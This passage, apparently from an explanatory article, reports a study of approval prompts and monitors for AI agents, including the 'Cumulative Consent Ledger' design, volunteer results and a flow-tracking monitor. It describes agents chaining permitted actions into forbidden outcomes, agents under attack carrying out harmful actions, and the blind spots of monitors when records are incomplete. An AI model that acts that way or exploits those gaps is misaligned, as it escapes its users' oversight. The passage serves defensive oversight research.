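Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the action to earlier ones. A *local* violation, such as an email to a forbidden address, is visible in the action itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in permission systems generally, where an agent combines individually allowed actions to produce a result that no single permission forbids.

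### Four principles for a better prompt

Hossain and colleagues' answer is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a prompt designed around the consequence of an action. It follows four principles:

- *Restate the user's intent.* The prompt quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- *Show the exact action.* The tool, file and recipient come from the software's own record and not from the agent's description. An approval should apply only to the exact action that the user saw, so the software must check again if any detail changes before the action runs.
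- *Combine the steps into a consequence.* One statement explains what the action would do, given what has already happened.
- *Make every claim checkable.* Each statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the prompt shows where evidence is missing.

For the invoices, the restriction "summary totals only" appears at the top of the screen. A statement just above the buttons begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that the agent would send that file to the approved auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction and decide.

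To produce such a statement, software must track information from file to file. Whenever the agent writes a file, a monitor records all the inputs the agent used and treats the new file as if it may contain material from any of them. This cautious assumption keeps sensitive material in the record when the agent copies or renames a file. But it can't show whether the new file contains the raw rows, because a correct file of totals is also derived from them. The monitor must also take into account how the agent made the file.

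### Four prompts compared

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Each person used one of four prompts, with 20 people per prompt. The actions involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing for an organization. Six of each person's 12 actions were harmful.

- The *conventional* prompt gave a short description of the action.
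- The *exact-action* prompt added the precise inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
- The *log* added the user's original instructions and a full list of earlier events in order of time.
- The *ledger* contained the same facts as the log, arranged according to the four principles.

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of arrangement alone. In the table, the gap is the legitimate approval rate minus the unsafe approval rate.

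| | Conventional | Exact action | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Gap | 37 points | 47 points | 55 points | 62 points |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
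| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

People approved fewer unsafe actions with each successive prompt design, from the conventional prompt to the ledger. They also approved slightly fewer harmless actions, but the gap between the two approval rates widened. The better prompts therefore helped people tell unsafe actions from harmless ones, and didn't just make them more cautious.

The exact-action prompt resembles current guidance. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that apps ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. People who saw the exact-action prompt still approved 43.3% of the unsafe actions. In the invoice example, the inputs would be the auditor's address and "report.csv", and neither reveals the problem.

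### More facts or a better arrangement

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger.

Part of the 22.5 points may come from showing the restriction, which the two simpler prompts didn't do. Lena usually remembers what she told her agent not to do, at least on the same day, so a reminder might help her less than it helped volunteers judging someone else's task. But she would have no other convenient way to learn a file's history.

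After adjusting for factors such as task type and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a 19.7-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase (the 95% credible interval), so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse.

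The interval is wide because the volunteers differed a great deal and each group had only 20 of them. The ledger group approved 29 unsafe actions, and the log group approved 39. Two volunteers who approve everything would add 12 unsafe approvals to their group, which could account for the whole difference.

People with the ledger approved cumulative violations about 9 percentage points less often than people with the log. They approved local violations, which they could have spotted without any history, about 8 points less often. These similar gaps raise some doubt about whether the ledger helps by connecting earlier steps, since that should make the most difference for cumulative violations. The ledger did seem more helpful in 12-step workflows, where people using it approved 13 of 60 unsafe actions, compared with 20 for people with the log. All these subgroups are too small for firm conclusions.

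When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each prompt. This may be because a single sentence leaves out too much when material has passed through three files. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a small diagram or explaining it step by step.

People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval (0.1 to 11 seconds) only just excludes zero. Even if the ledger doesn't improve people's decisions, it probably saves them some reading.

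### If the monitor is wrong

The volunteers always saw correct statements about consequences. In a product, the monitor would have to work out the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately, without volunteers. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. Among 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and could not judge two.

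A miss is especially dangerous if the prompt still shows a neat, official-looking summary. Reviewers of Magentic-UI's work became more confident in their mistakes when a display put a green tick next to a false claim. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say a future study should show people wrong or incomplete summaries.

The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. An agent that works through a browser would probably leave similar gaps in its record.

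It also depends on the user stating a restriction, such as "summary totals only". General warnings about sensitive data are a poor substitute. Without a stated restriction to compare against, the monitor caught only 30 of the 80 cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from five to 15.

If the monitor can recognize a violation, it could block the action instead of asking a person. The researchers tried this with two small language models as agents. Without blocking, the agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. With blocking, they did so in six and seven. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The scenarios differed from those the volunteers saw, so the results can't show that the monitor judges better than a person with the ledger. But they make it hard to justify asking a person about an action that the software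 has already identified as forbidden.

Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle the clear cases and asking people when evidence is missing, while telling them what is missing. People would get fewer prompts, each about a case the software couldn't settle. Their answers might be worse than in the study, though, because these cases would have the least evidence.

### What the extra reading costs

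Decisions took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and people rated the work much more demanding. Fifty prompts would take Tomas about 28 minutes instead of 14. Confirming the three actions for her trip would take Lena less than a minute longer.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the agent proposes something harmful. Half of the proposals in the study were harmful, far more than in ordinary use. At that rate, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger prevents one unsafe approval for every six or seven decisions, in exchange for about two minutes of extra reading.

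Suppose instead that one proposal in 100 is harmful and people judge as well as they did in the study. The ledger then prevents one unsafe approval for every 325 decisions, but over those decisions people spend about an hour and a half more reading and refuse about 19 more harmless actions. A needless refusal doesn't have to delay the work much. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets users attach a comment when they answer "No", and the agent receives it as the reason and continues.

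Even this calculation is probably too favourable because of the low-prevalence effect. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so they provide little evidence of how people would read their five-hundredth ledger. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Designs that force people to look at one line, like those tested on software installation prompts, might direct attention to the consequence, but they would add even more time.

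Detailed prompts therefore suit decisions that are both rare and serious. An hour and a half of reading is worthwhile if it stops a €5,000 transfer to the wrong account, but not if it stops an edit that Tomas could reverse in seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. A product could use the same information to decide which actions need the longer prompt.
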